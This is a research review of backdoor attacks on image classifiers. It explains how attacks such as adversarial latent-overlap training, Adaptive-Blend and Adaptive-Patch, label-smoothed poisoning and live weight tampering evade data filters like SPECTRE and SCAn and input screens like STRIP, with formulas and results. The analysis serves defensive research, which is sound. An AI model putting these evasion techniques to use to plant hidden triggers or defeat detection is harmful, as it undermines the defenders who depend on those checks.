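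Chen and colleagues also considered how an attacker might evade activation clustering. The poisoned images would have to produce the same activations as genuine images of the target class, in a network whose design and training the attacker doesn't control. They saw no obvious way to do this while keeping a convenient trigger such as a Post-it, but they called for further work.

### How well the filters handle static attacks

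Later tests confirm that both filters can stop BadNets. A later version of *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), described earlier, tested them on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images. Spectral signatures removed 98% of the poisoned images and cut attack success from 99.9% to 1.3%. Activation clustering removed all of them and cut attack success to 1.1%. But when the trigger was a picture blended faintly into the whole image, attack success was still 58.6% after spectral filtering, and clustering removed nothing. The spectral filter also discarded 15% of a clean dataset, because it removes the highest-scoring examples from every class.

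An attacker who can poison enough of the data can defeat the filters without any special design. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, added a plain BadNets patch to CIFAR-10 images and relabeled enough of them to make up half of the target class. The trigger worked 97.2% of the time. Spectral scores ranked poisoned images above clean ones with an AUC of 0.545, little better than guessing, and clustering flagged no images. Clustering probably failed because Tamang's version ignores any cluster that makes up more than 35% of its class.

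Tamang did not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the scoring formula suggests a reason. When the clean and poisoned groups are the same size, the class average lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it. If the invented class had eight poisoned examples instead of two, all at a horizontal position of 10, each would score 25, while half of the clean examples would score 16 and the other half 36. The groups would still be far apart, but the scores would not distinguish them. Tran and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case because it requires the poisoned share to be below one half. A defender should also be suspicious of a class that has suddenly doubled in size.

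### Training the two groups to overlap

Tan and Shokri, in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave the attacker control of training and removed the gap between the groups, which a backdoor doesn't need in order to work. The last part of the network, C, takes only the representation H(x) as input. It outputs "80" if H(x) lies where the representations of 80 signs lie, whether or not H(x) still contains evidence of the white square. Ordinary training leaves that evidence in place because nothing penalizes it.

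The penalty comes from the attack's second network, a discriminator D that guesses from H(x) whether the image carries the trigger. The correct answer, B(x), is 1 for a triggered image and 0 for a clean one. The discriminator learns by reducing its own error:

loss_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

Meanwhile, the classifier learns by reducing

loss(C(H(x)), y) − λ · loss_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images and the target label on triggered ones. Because the second term is subtracted, training also rewards the classifier when the discriminator is wrong, and λ sets the weight of that reward. Whenever the discriminator finds a remaining difference between the groups, the classifier learns to reduce it.

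Tan and Shokri tested this with two network designs, VGG and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They put a white square on 5% of the training images and gave those images the target label. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same poisoned data. They then filtered the data using each network's representations, trained a new model on what remained, and measured how often the trigger still worked:

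| Network and dataset | Spectral signatures, ordinary training | Spectral signatures, adversarial training | Activation clustering, ordinary training | Activation clustering, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

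The columns for ordinary training supply the baseline that an evasion result needs. Both filters worked in all four settings until the attacker adapted.

The spectral filter removed little more of the poison than random deletion would have, and sometimes less. On CIFAR-10, poisoned images made up 31% of the target class, so the filter discarded about 46% of that class. Discarding images at random would have left about 54% of the poison, while the filter left 47% with VGG and 63% with DenseNet. On traffic signs it did worse than chance. It discarded 69% of the target class, so random deletion would have left 31% of the poison, but 54% and 69% survived. Many poisoned images must have been closer to the class average along the top direction than the genuine ones were.

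The results for clustering are less uniform. Tan and Shokri measured how well the clusters matched the real groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random split. With VGG on CIFAR-10, the index fell from 0.998 to 0.0006. On traffic signs it fell only to 0.642, so k-means still separated much of the poison. Attack success after retraining was 74.3% on traffic signs and 76.4% with DenseNet on CIFAR-10. Those rates are still a serious threat, but the discriminator didn't always erase the difference between poisoned and clean examples.

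These figures also favor the defender, because Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender always removed the cluster with the higher share of poison. Exclusionary reclassification might not identify that cluster. The test requires a new network without the backdoor, but if both clusters contain poisoned images, the new network learns the backdoor too. It then gives the suspect images their target label, so the cluster appears legitimate.

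Tan and Shokri reported attack success after filtering but not the clean accuracy of the retrained models, so their results don't show whether evasion made the models worse at their ordinary task. A later attack, Wasserstein Backdoor, suggests that any loss of accuracy can be small. It replaces the discriminator with a direct measure of the distance between the two distributions (*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, 2022). *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack can succeed almost every time without harming performance on clean data.

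Control of training doesn't guarantee that poisoned and clean examples will overlap in latent space. Qi and colleagues listed DFST among the attacks that aim to reduce latent separation. But *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a silhouette score of 0.52 for DFST on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, about the same as the 0.51 for BadNets. Clustering also still detects some newer attacks that hide the trigger well in the image. *3S-Attack* (2025) reports that its attack was partially detected by activation clustering because the poisoned images still formed recognizable groups.

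### Why would the attacker hand over the poisoned data?

An attacker who controls training can withhold the poisoned data. Jia and colleagues point out that a client who outsources training can't use either filter, because the client can't know which data the server really used. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, lists inspecting training data as a possible countermeasure when attackers tamper with data collection, but not when they do the training.

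Tajalli and colleagues also tested DFBA, which plants a backdoor by modifying the model directly and poisons no training examples. The trigger worked 100% of the time on all four datasets. DFBA doesn't try to make triggered inputs overlap with clean ones in the latent representation, and by one of their measures the two lay farther apart than for any other attack that they tested. Even so, a filter for training data can't detect it. Many attackers who control training therefore don't need a method as elaborate as Tan and Shokri's.

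The attack also fails against a defender who has the poisoned data and trains a new network on it, as both original methods prescribe. The overlap exists only in the attacker's network, and the poisoned images are ordinary BadNets images. In Tan and Shokri's results for ordinary training, which is what such a defender would do, both filters reduced attack success to 1.9% or less.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes an attack that uses a special training loss to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. The trigger worked 80.8% of the time in the attacker's model, but only 1.9% of the time after the defender trained on the data with the paper's own method. Part of that drop is due to the method, which does more than ordinary retraining. But the paper also attributes the drop to the fact that this kind of stealth is hard to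 transfer to a model trained without the attacker's loss.

The remaining case is a defender who has the poisoned data and trusts representations from a network the attacker trained. A user might download a model together with its dataset and use that model for the filter to avoid training a separate one. This would save little work, since the user has to retrain after filtering anyway. A more worrying possibility is that an attacker combines poisoned data with a tampered training library like the one Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov imagined, because the defender would then believe they had trained the network themselves.

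Tan and Shokri's attack is outside the threat model of both filters, but it weakens Tran and colleagues' suggestion that spectral signatures are a barrier to designing backdoor attacks. Tran and colleagues reasoned that an undetectable attack would have to prevent training from creating the signatures, and Tan and Shokri showed that an extra term in the training objective can do this. This result matters most for defenses that have to use the representations of a model someone else trained, including the pruning method that Tan and Shokri also attacked.

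Jia and colleagues propose a way for clients who can't train a model themselves to check the training. The client sends randomly chosen stretches of the training run to several cloud providers and compares the models they return. Honest providers should return similar models, while a provider that inserts a backdoor should return a noticeably different one. In a test where half of the providers were malicious and each of those inserted a different backdoor, the method correctly identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. It assumes that malicious providers don't collude and that at least some providers are honest.

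## Can an attacker who only supplies training data evade the same filters?

An attacker who only supplies training data can't use Tan and Shokri's method, because the victim chooses the loss and runs the training. Instead, the attacker has to find images and labels that make ordinary training mix clean and poisoned examples in the latent representation.

The filters had also improved. SCAn (2019) and SPECTRE (2021) can find much fainter differences than spectral signatures and activation clustering can, and both were nearly perfect in their designers' tests.

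### SCAn and the source-specific attack

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) observed in *Demon in the Variant* that an ordinary trigger dominates the latent representation of any image that carries it. They poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 triggered images from a single class. The network trained on this data gave the target label to more than half of the triggered images from all classes, and to 98.7% of triggered images that didn't belong to any class.

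Their attack, TaCT, weakens this dominance with a source-specific backdoor, which is meant to work only on images from one class. Triggered images from other classes keep their correct labels in the training data, so the network has to combine the trigger with features of the source class. As a result, poisoned images keep more of their ordinary content in the latent representation. In one test, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class and 4.7% of images from other classes.

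TaCT made activation clustering much less reliable. On traffic signs, the defense could catch 95% of the classes infected with ordinary backdoors without flagging any clean ones. To catch as many classes infected with TaCT, it had to flag 77.5% of the clean ones.

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn in response. It treats each latent representation r as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

Here μ is the center of the image's class, and ε is variation from things like lighting and camera angle. SCAn assumes that ε follows the same distribution in every class, since photographs of stop signs and of 80 km/h signs differ in lighting and angle in much the same way. The defender estimates this distribution from a small set of clean images. SCAn then fits each class in two ways, once with a single center and once with two centers that have the same variation around them, and compares the fits:

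J = 2 log (P(class | two centers) ÷ P(class | one center))

Two centers usually fit at least slightly better than one, so SCAn flags a class only if its J is far above those of the other classes. It measures the gap with the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does for mask sizes. SCAn has an estimate of ordinary variation, whereas activation clustering examines each class separately and can easily confuse a planted group with that variation.

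Against TaCT, SCAn caught 95% of the infected classes while flagging 0.15% of the clean ones on traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10. It began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers with different target labels, although a larger set of clean images helped.

Tang and colleagues also tried to evade SCAn. They repeatedly poisoned the data, trained a network, ran SCAn and adjusted the trigger to lower the target class's score. After 10,000 rounds and a month of computing, the score had not fallen meaningfully. But they changed only the trigger's appearance and kept TaCT's way of labeling images, so the search covered a small part of what a data-only attacker can do.

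### How SPECTRE amplifies a faint signal

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) kept the threat model of spectral signatures and addressed a weakness in its scoring. Spectral signatures scores images along the direction in which a class varies most, but that direction may reflect variation among the clean images rather than the difference between clean and poisoned ones.

Suppose a network represents each image as a point in two dimensions. The clean images in a class have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Poisoned images make up 5% of the class, have the same spread, and lie 6 units higher on average. The total variance is 100 horizontally and about 2.7 vertically, so spectral signatures scores the images by their horizontal position, which is unrelated to whether they are poisoned.

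SPECTRE first whitens the data, rescaling it so that the clean images vary equally in all directions. In the example, the variance is then 1 horizontally and 2.7 vertically, so the direction that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones now has the most variance.

The defender doesn't know which images are clean, and rescaling by the variance of the whole class would bring both variances to exactly 1 and hide the poison again. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the same argument for data with many dimensions: after this kind of whitening, the top direction would align with the poison only by chance. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the clean mean and covariance, which a small share of outliers can't distort much. In one test with 125 poisoned images, whitening with the ordinary covariance removed none of them,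 while the robust version removed 124.

SPECTRE then gives each whitened representation z an outlier score:

score = zᵀQz ÷ trace(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) ÷ (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and I is the identity matrix. Q gives more weight to directions with more variance than clean data should have. If α is 0, all directions count equally, and if α is very large, only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which in the example gives the vertical direction about 55 times the weight of the horizontal one. They adapted the score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which noted that methods using only the top direction don't properly account for outliers that differ from one another.

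Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE against a split trigger, in which each of 500 poisoned images carried one of three colored pixels and the attacker used all three together at test time. The attack succeeded 99.0% of the time without a defense, 97.0% after spectral signatures, 96.3% after activation clustering and 0% after SPECTRE. Across 15 tests with pixel and wave-pattern triggers, networks retrained after SPECTRE gave the target label to at most 0.4% of triggered images. Hayase and colleagues claimed that SPECTRE removes the backdoor completely, even where earlier filters cannot detect the poison.

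### Mixing the groups through the data alone

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks that evade all four filters without any control over training. Adaptive-Blend faintly blends a picture into the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch adds small patches.

The first is to leave some triggered images correctly labeled. The attacker adds triggers to images from all classes and assigns the labels at random:

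label = target label with probability 1 − η, correct label with probability η

A network that predicted the target label whenever the trigger appeared would misclassify the correctly labeled images that contain it, so training discourages a very strong internal signal for the trigger. To fit the data, the network has to combine the trigger with details of each image, so the latent representation contains a more even mixture of the two. TaCT also uses correct labels, but it assigns them by class, which leaves the network a fairly simple rule to learn. SPECTRE removed all of TaCT's mislabeled images in Qi and colleagues' tests.

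Correct labels also make the backdoor less reliable, because they teach the network to ignore the trigger some of the time. The second idea is to compensate by putting weakened or partial triggers in the training images and saving the full trigger for test time. The full trigger then gives the network stronger evidence for the target label than any correctly labeled training image did. The triggers also vary across training images, so the poisoned images are less likely to form a tight group in latent space.

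In the two-number example, suppose the attack reduces the vertical gap between the groups from 6 units to 1. After whitening, the vertical variance is only about 1.05, and most poisoned images lie well within the range of the clean ones. SPECTRE can amplify a faint difference between two groups, but it does little to separate them when they overlap in every direction.

### What the four filters removed

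Qi and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabeled images, about 0.3% of the training data. They compared them with six existing attacks, including BadNets, TaCT, a clean-label attack and Nguyen and Tran's input-dependent triggers. SPECTRE removed between 96.4% and 100% of the poison in all six, and attack success after retraining was at most 7.7%. The two adaptive attacks gave very different results:

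| Filter | Static blended trigger: poison removed | Adaptive-Blend: poison removed | Adaptive-Blend: success after retraining | Adaptive-Patch: poison removed | Adaptive-Patch: success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.2% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
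| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

The evidence is strongest for SPECTRE, which caught almost all of the poison from the static blended attack and almost none from Adaptive-Blend in the same setup. The zeros for activation clustering prove little, because it also removed none of the poison from two static attacks, the blended trigger and ISSBA, which hides a different invisible trigger in each image. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of mislabeled images to 300, clustering removed 85.3% of the poison from the static blended attack but still none from ISSBA. Its earlier failure on the blended attack was therefore probably due to the small amount of poison.

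SCAn also missed the static blended trigger in the main test, but another experiment shows that the adaptation matters. When Qi and colleagues ran the patch attack with the same triggers but without the correctly labeled images, SCAn removed 92.0% of the poison and SPECTRE removed 94.7%. Both removed none of it when those images were included. *TED-LaST* (2025), which presents a later defense, likewise attributes SCAn's weakness to attacks that suppress the separation between clean and poisoned representations.

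The tests favored the defender. Qi and colleagues gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the true number of mislabeled images, which a real defender would have to guess. They also ran the filters on networks trained with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and reported whichever result was better for the defense. For SCAn, they used a lower alarm threshold than its designers had.

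Giving the static attacks as many triggered images as Adaptive-Blend didn't help them. Adaptive-Blend used 300 in total, 150 mislabeled and 150 with correct labels. When the static attacks used 300 mislabeled images, SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poison each time.

Both ideas are necessary, as tests of the blended attack against SPECTRE show:

| Version of the blended attack | Success without a defense | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after retraining |
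|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Correct labels only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Weak, varied triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The split triggers that SPECTRE defeated in 2021 correspond roughly to the third row. When Qi and colleagues added correctly labeled images to a split-pixel attack, the share of poison that SPECTRE removed fell from 64.0% to 10.0%, and the attack's success rate after retraining rose from 2.4% to 62.5%.

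### Costs and limits of the evasion

How much reliability these attacks lose depends on the trigger. Without a defense, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for its static counterpart. Adaptive-Patch lost about one percentage point compared with the same patches without correct labels. Neither attack noticeably reduced clean accuracy, which was 91.6% for Adaptive-Blend and 91.5% for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on clean data.

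The attacker also has to get the amount of poison about right. With 50 mislabeled images, Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time. As the number approached 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labeled images. A real attacker may not know how large the victim's final dataset will be or how much of the planted data it will include.

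Qi and colleagues also used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the flat boundary in latent space that best separated the two groups. The two distributions still differed, although much less than in the static attacks. A defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, but a better filter might find some of the same difference without that knowledge. Qi and colleagues left open whether a data-only attacker can remove the difference entirely.

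The attacks worked less consistently in other settings. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all of the poison from two static attacks and none from the adaptive ones, but Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 60.8% of the time even without a defense. With VGG-16, a different network design, spectral signatures removed more than half of the poison from both adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. The same defense also removed 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch poison on German traffic signs, but discarded a quarter of the clean data. SPECTRE removed none of the adaptive poison on traffic signs, but this is weak evidence of evasion because it also removed none of the poison from three static attacks there.

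Defenses that don't depend on latent separability can still work. Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2%. It left Adaptive-Blend at 72.4%, but Neural Cleanse had also failed against the static blended trigger. An attacker who wants to evade both kinds of defense would therefore do better with Adaptive-Blend, even though it otherwise succeeds less often than Adaptive-Patch.

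### Later filters

Several later filters look for evidence outside the last layer. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) agree that advanced attacks can easily bypass single-layer filters. Their method, *FLARE*, takes the most abnormal activation from each feature map (a grid of activations that respond to one kind of pattern) in every hidden layer. It then divides the whole dataset into two clusters and flags the one that stays together better as the clustering becomes stricter. This could catch poison that is visible only in earlier layers. But FLARE's main tests leave out Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, and the attacks they do include poison 10% of the data. Qi and colleagues' attacks had already lost much of their stealth at about 2%.

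*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compares the suspect network's predictions with those of CLIP, the image-and-text model mentioned earlier. Its main experiments assume an attacker who is unaware of the defense. In a separate test, the attacker borrows Adaptive-Blend's partial, weakened triggers and poisons 5% of the data. Many poisoned images escaped detection, but the paper notes that most of the strongly triggered ones were caught. This is only partly reassuring, because Adaptive-Blend plants its backdoor with weakly triggered images.

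A defender can also inspect the trained model instead of filtering the data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tries to separate evidence of a backdoor from the target class's normal features. It reports very good results against Adaptive-Blend. The method also remained effective against a new variant in which the target class was "dog" and the trigger was a dog's face, so the trigger shared features with the target class.

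The most direct reply from a filter comes from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, who don't use latent representations at all. They add random noise to each training image and measure how much the network's class probabilities p change:

score(x) = average over noisy copies of the largest change in any class probability between p(x) and p(x + noise)

A trigger tends to keep the network's prediction stable under noise, so RPP flags images with unusually low scores. It sets the threshold using clean images.

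Lin and colleagues tested RPP on versions of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, RPP caught 86.7% of Adaptive-Blend's poison and 87.4% of Adaptive-Patch's. In the same test, spectral signatures and activation clustering caught between 11.7% and 21.3% of the poison. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, RPP's rates fell to 69.2% and 66.1%, and it wrongly flagged about 15% of the clean images.

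These results show that the adaptive attacks leave traces a filter can find, but they aren't directly comparable with the original results. Lin and colleagues made sure every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas the original Adaptive-Blend reached 76.5%, so they may have tested a stronger version that was also easier to detect. The comparison also leaves out attack success after retraining.

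Lin and colleagues also attacked RPP themselves. In one test, a fifth of the triggered images kept their correct labels and had noise added to make the network's predictions less stable. RPP caught 90.0% of the poison when the classes were equal in size and 59.7% when the largest was 200 times the size of the smallest. This attack used a BadNets trigger and a smaller share of correctly labeled images than either of Qi and colleagues' attacks, so a stronger combination of the two approaches might evade RPP more often. Lin and colleagues don't claim that RPP withstands every adaptive attack.

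## How were STRIP and SentiNet, which screen incoming inputs, evaded?

An input screen checks each image as it reaches the running model. Neural Cleanse has to search for an unknown trigger, but a screen can examine the real one, because an attacker must submit an image containing the trigger to use the backdoor. However, the screen must check images quickly, one at a time, and the attacker chooses the image.

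*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) and *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) are the two best-known early screens. *SentiNet* looks for the part of an image that drives the prediction, while *STRIP* tests whether the prediction stays the same after heavy changes to the whole image.

### How STRIP uses blended images

STRIP makes several copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different clean image. Blending a stop sign with a yield sign makes an ordinary model's prediction uncertain. But if the stop sign carries a white square that triggers the label "80", the square is still visible in every blend, and the backdoored model still predicts "80".

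STRIP measures this with entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one class and grows as the probability spreads over more classes. The score is the average entropy over N blends:

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability the model assigns to class i for blend n. STRIP rejects the image if H is below a threshold.

Suppose a model has three classes, "stop", "yield" and "80", and STRIP uses three blends. For a clean stop sign, the model outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The entropies are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, and their average, H, is about 1.33. For a stop sign with the trigger, the model outputs (0, 0, 1) twice and (0, 0.1, 0.9) once, and H is about 0.16.

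The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. They choose a false rejection rate (the share of clean inputs they are willing to reject), run STRIP on the images, assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, and calculate the score that the chosen share should fall below. If clean images average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold for a 1% false rejection rate is 1.2 − 2.33 × 0.3, or about 0.5. At that threshold, STRIP would accept the clean stop sign and reject the triggered one.

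Gao and colleagues ran five tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. At a 1% false rejection rate, STRIP accepted 1.85% of the digits with a small square trigger and no triggered images in the other four tests. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took only 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the prediction itself.

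The formula measures how confident the model is about each blend, not whether all the blends receive the same label. If a backdoored model labeled every blend "80" but gave the probabilities (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) each time, H would be about 1.37. That is higher than the clean stop sign's score, so STRIP would accept the image even though the trigger had determined every label.

### Triggers that don't override the image

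STRIP's threat model assumes an attacker who has full access to the training data and the model and can choose the trigger's pattern, size and position. The main restriction is that the trigger must work on images of every class. Within that limit, Gao and colleagues tried nearly transparent triggers, a cartoon cat blended over the whole image, ten triggers for ten different labels, and ten triggers for one label. STRIP accepted at most 0.1% of the triggered images in any of these tests, although large triggers and many backdoored labels had both defeated Neural Cleanse.

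An all-to-all backdoor falls outside the restriction because its target depends on the true class. In Veldanda and Garg's version, the trigger made a model classify each handwritten digit as the next one up, so a 3 became a 4 and an 8 became a 9. The model still has to recognize the digit to give the attacker's answer. When STRIP blends a triggered 3 with an 8, the model's prediction is split between 4 and 9, much as it would be split between 3 and 8 without the trigger.

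This backdoor worked on 95.91% of triggered digits, and STRIP accepted 99.22% of them at a 3% false rejection rate. In Gao and colleagues' digit test, with the square trigger and the same false rejection rate, STRIP accepted 0.75%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and triggers, but the gap is too large for those differences to matter much.

Source-specific backdoors cause a similar problem. Gao and colleagues trained one that worked on 98.2% of triggered images from seven source classes but on no more than 20% of images from either of two other classes. STRIP's scores for clean and triggered images had visibly different distributions, but Gao and colleagues conceded that STRIP appears ineffective against this attack because a defender without triggered examples can't tell where to set the detection threshold.

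They left such attacks out of scope, reasoning that an attacker who wants to target particular inputs might prefer adversarial examples, which don't require tampering with the model. This argument is fair for triggers made for a single image, but weaker for an all-to-all backdoor, whose one fixed pattern works on every digit and takes no computation to apply.

Triggers made for a single image also evade STRIP. Nguyen and Tran's input-dependent triggers stop working when STRIP blends the image with another, so the entropy scores covered about the same range as a clean model's. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), which introduced the ISSBA attack, reports much higher entropy for ISSBA than for the other attacks it tested on ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces.

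### Evasion within STRIP's scope

Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on STRIP, their own method. They took 600 triggered training images, blended each with ten clean images, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. This trained the model to make uncertain predictions on the kind of image that STRIP creates. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and STRIP's scores for clean and triggered images became similar.

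But the attack raised the scores of clean images above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. Clean images averaged 1.11 in a model with an ordinary backdoor and the same trigger. A defender who runs STRIP on their own clean images before using the model could therefore notice that something is wrong, even though STRIP can no longer pick out triggered inputs.

Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, removed this sign. Their attacker breaks into the computer that runs the model and overwrites some of its weights in memory. To find the new weights, they retrained the model with two added penalties:

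total loss = ordinary loss + λ₁ · (μ − μ₀)² ÷ μ₀ + λ₂ · (σ − σ₀)² ÷ σ₀

μ₀ and σ₀ describe the average and spread of the entropy before the attack, and μ and σ describe them during retraining. The penalties push the scores of blended images, with or without the trigger, back toward the original distribution.

On handwritten digits, the clean and triggered distributions became nearly identical to each other and to the original. Evading detection this way lowered clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36% and attack success from 99.97% to 95.16%. Costales and colleagues showed the distributions but gave no acceptance rate. When two distributions nearly coincide, though, any threshold that rejects 1% of clean images will reject few triggered ones.

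This attack used four white pixels as a trigger to turn any digit into a 5, so it contradicts STRIP's claim more directly than an all-to-all backdoor does. Breaking into a running computer goes beyond STRIP's threat model, but an outside trainer could apply the same penalties before handing over the model. Digits are an easy task, though, and the loss of accuracy might be larger on a harder one.

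### Backdoors with low confidence

Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, evaded STRIP by altering only the training data. They observed that an attack succeeds if the target label is even slightly more probable than any other. BadNets pushes that probability close to 100%, which is higher than the attacker needs, and STRIP detects it.

Like Qi and colleagues' attacks, Peng and colleagues' attack gives a triggered training image the target label only some of the time and otherwise leaves the correct label. The model then learns to treat the trigger as moderate evidence for the target class. Peng and colleagues set the probability of relabeling separately for each image. An image that already resembles the target class keeps its correct label more often, because it needs less added evidence to be classified as the target.

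One such trigger can be unreliable, so they planted four different ones and let the attacker combine them. With all four in the image, the attacks succeeded at least 94.3% of the time in every test, and clean accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the ordinary backdoor's. The table gives the share of triggered images that STRIP accepted at a 1% false rejection rate, for the BadNets patch and for the warped images of WaNet:

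| Dataset | BadNets, ordinary | BadNets, low confidence | WaNet, ordinary | WaNet, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0% | 99.6% | 1.8% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0.2% | 98.9% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | 0.0% | 98.8% | 27.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |

The BadNets results on digits, signs and faces are the best evidence that an attacker can evade STRIP within its threat model. The patch works on images of every class and always targets one label, STRIP detected the static version almost perfectly in the same setup, and the adaptive version needed no control over training. The evidence is slightly weaker because Peng and colleagues measured attack success with all four triggers present but did not specify how many triggers were on the images in the STRIP test. Each additional trigger makes both the attack more reliable and the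 prediction more confident, so the highest success rate and the best evasion may not come from the same images.

STRIP had already failed against the ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 row is not evidence of evasion. Peng and colleagues found that quite a few clean images had very low entropy, which lowered the threshold so far that nearly every triggered image was above it. Gao and colleagues had reported no errors on the same dataset. Their model reached about 87% clean accuracy and Peng and colleagues' about 94%, so the more accurate model may have stayed confident about more of the blended images. However, Gao and colleagues had also found that STRIP worked better on an eight-layer network than on a less accurate two-layer one. Neither study isolated the cause of the different CIFAR-10 results.

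### Letting the attacker choose the image

The attacker can adjust the trigger after the defender has set the detection threshold. The weakened training triggers that Qi and colleagues used against data filters may also help against STRIP. Blending a test image with a clean one weakens its full-strength trigger toward the strength used in training, where many images with the trigger kept their correct labels. The prediction should then become less certain. Strengthening the trigger makes the attack more reliable but reduces this protection.

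In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, the attacker trains an ordinary backdoor, then weakens it by training on triggered images with their correct labels. The attacker keeps a copy of the finished model, uses it to find images on which the trigger still works, and submits only those. STRIP clearly separated clean from triggered images when the backdoor was strong, but their scores overlapped substantially after it was weakened.

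That overlap is weaker evidence of evasion than it appears. If a trigger seldom works, most triggered images behave like clean ones, and a screen has little to detect. The comparison should isolate STRIP's scores for the few images that do reach the target label, but it seems to have pooled them with the rest. The paper also gives distributions instead of error rates.

Other reports of failure are based on even less evidence. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) tested STRIP on 20 images from one class, with and without the trigger, and STRIP flagged none. Twenty images are enough to show that detection was poor, but the paper didn't test an ordinary backdoor for comparison, so it's unclear whether the attack was responsible.

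The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) argues that evaluations must include triggers that change at test time. It also calls for tests of hybrid attacks, which work only when a poisoned model receives an image that the attacker has specially altered.

### How SentiNet isolates the trigger

SentiNet targets attacks that occupy a small, connected part of an image and work on any image. It covers both backdoors and adversarial patches, which are stickers that fool a model nobody has tampered with.

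SentiNet first uses Grad-CAM, a standard method for making a heatmap of the regions that contribute most to a given class. In a photograph of a face with a trigger in the corner, the heatmap may cover both. SentiNet therefore makes heatmaps for other classes that the model recognizes in pieces of the image, and subtracts the areas they share with the first heatmap, ideally leaving only the trigger.

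SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto a set of clean images and counts how many switch to the suspicious label. A trigger switches most of them, but a large piece of an ordinary photograph can too, by covering up what was there. To tell these cases apart, SentiNet fills the same region with random noise, pastes it again, and records the model's average confidence. If the noise barely lowers the confidence, the region wasn't covering much that the model needed, so its content must have caused the switch. SentiNet fits a curve to the results for clean images and flags inputs that fall well beyond it.

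Chou and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with a trigger designed to excite particular neurons. SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 images that fooled the model and flagged at most 0.5% of clean images. It did worse on a BadNets traffic-sign model with a yellow flower as the trigger, catching 114 of 134 and flagging 13% of the clean signs. The researchers attributed this to the model's coarser heatmaps. SentiNet also took about 2.5 seconds per image, which they considered acceptable for face recognition but perhaps impractical for driving.

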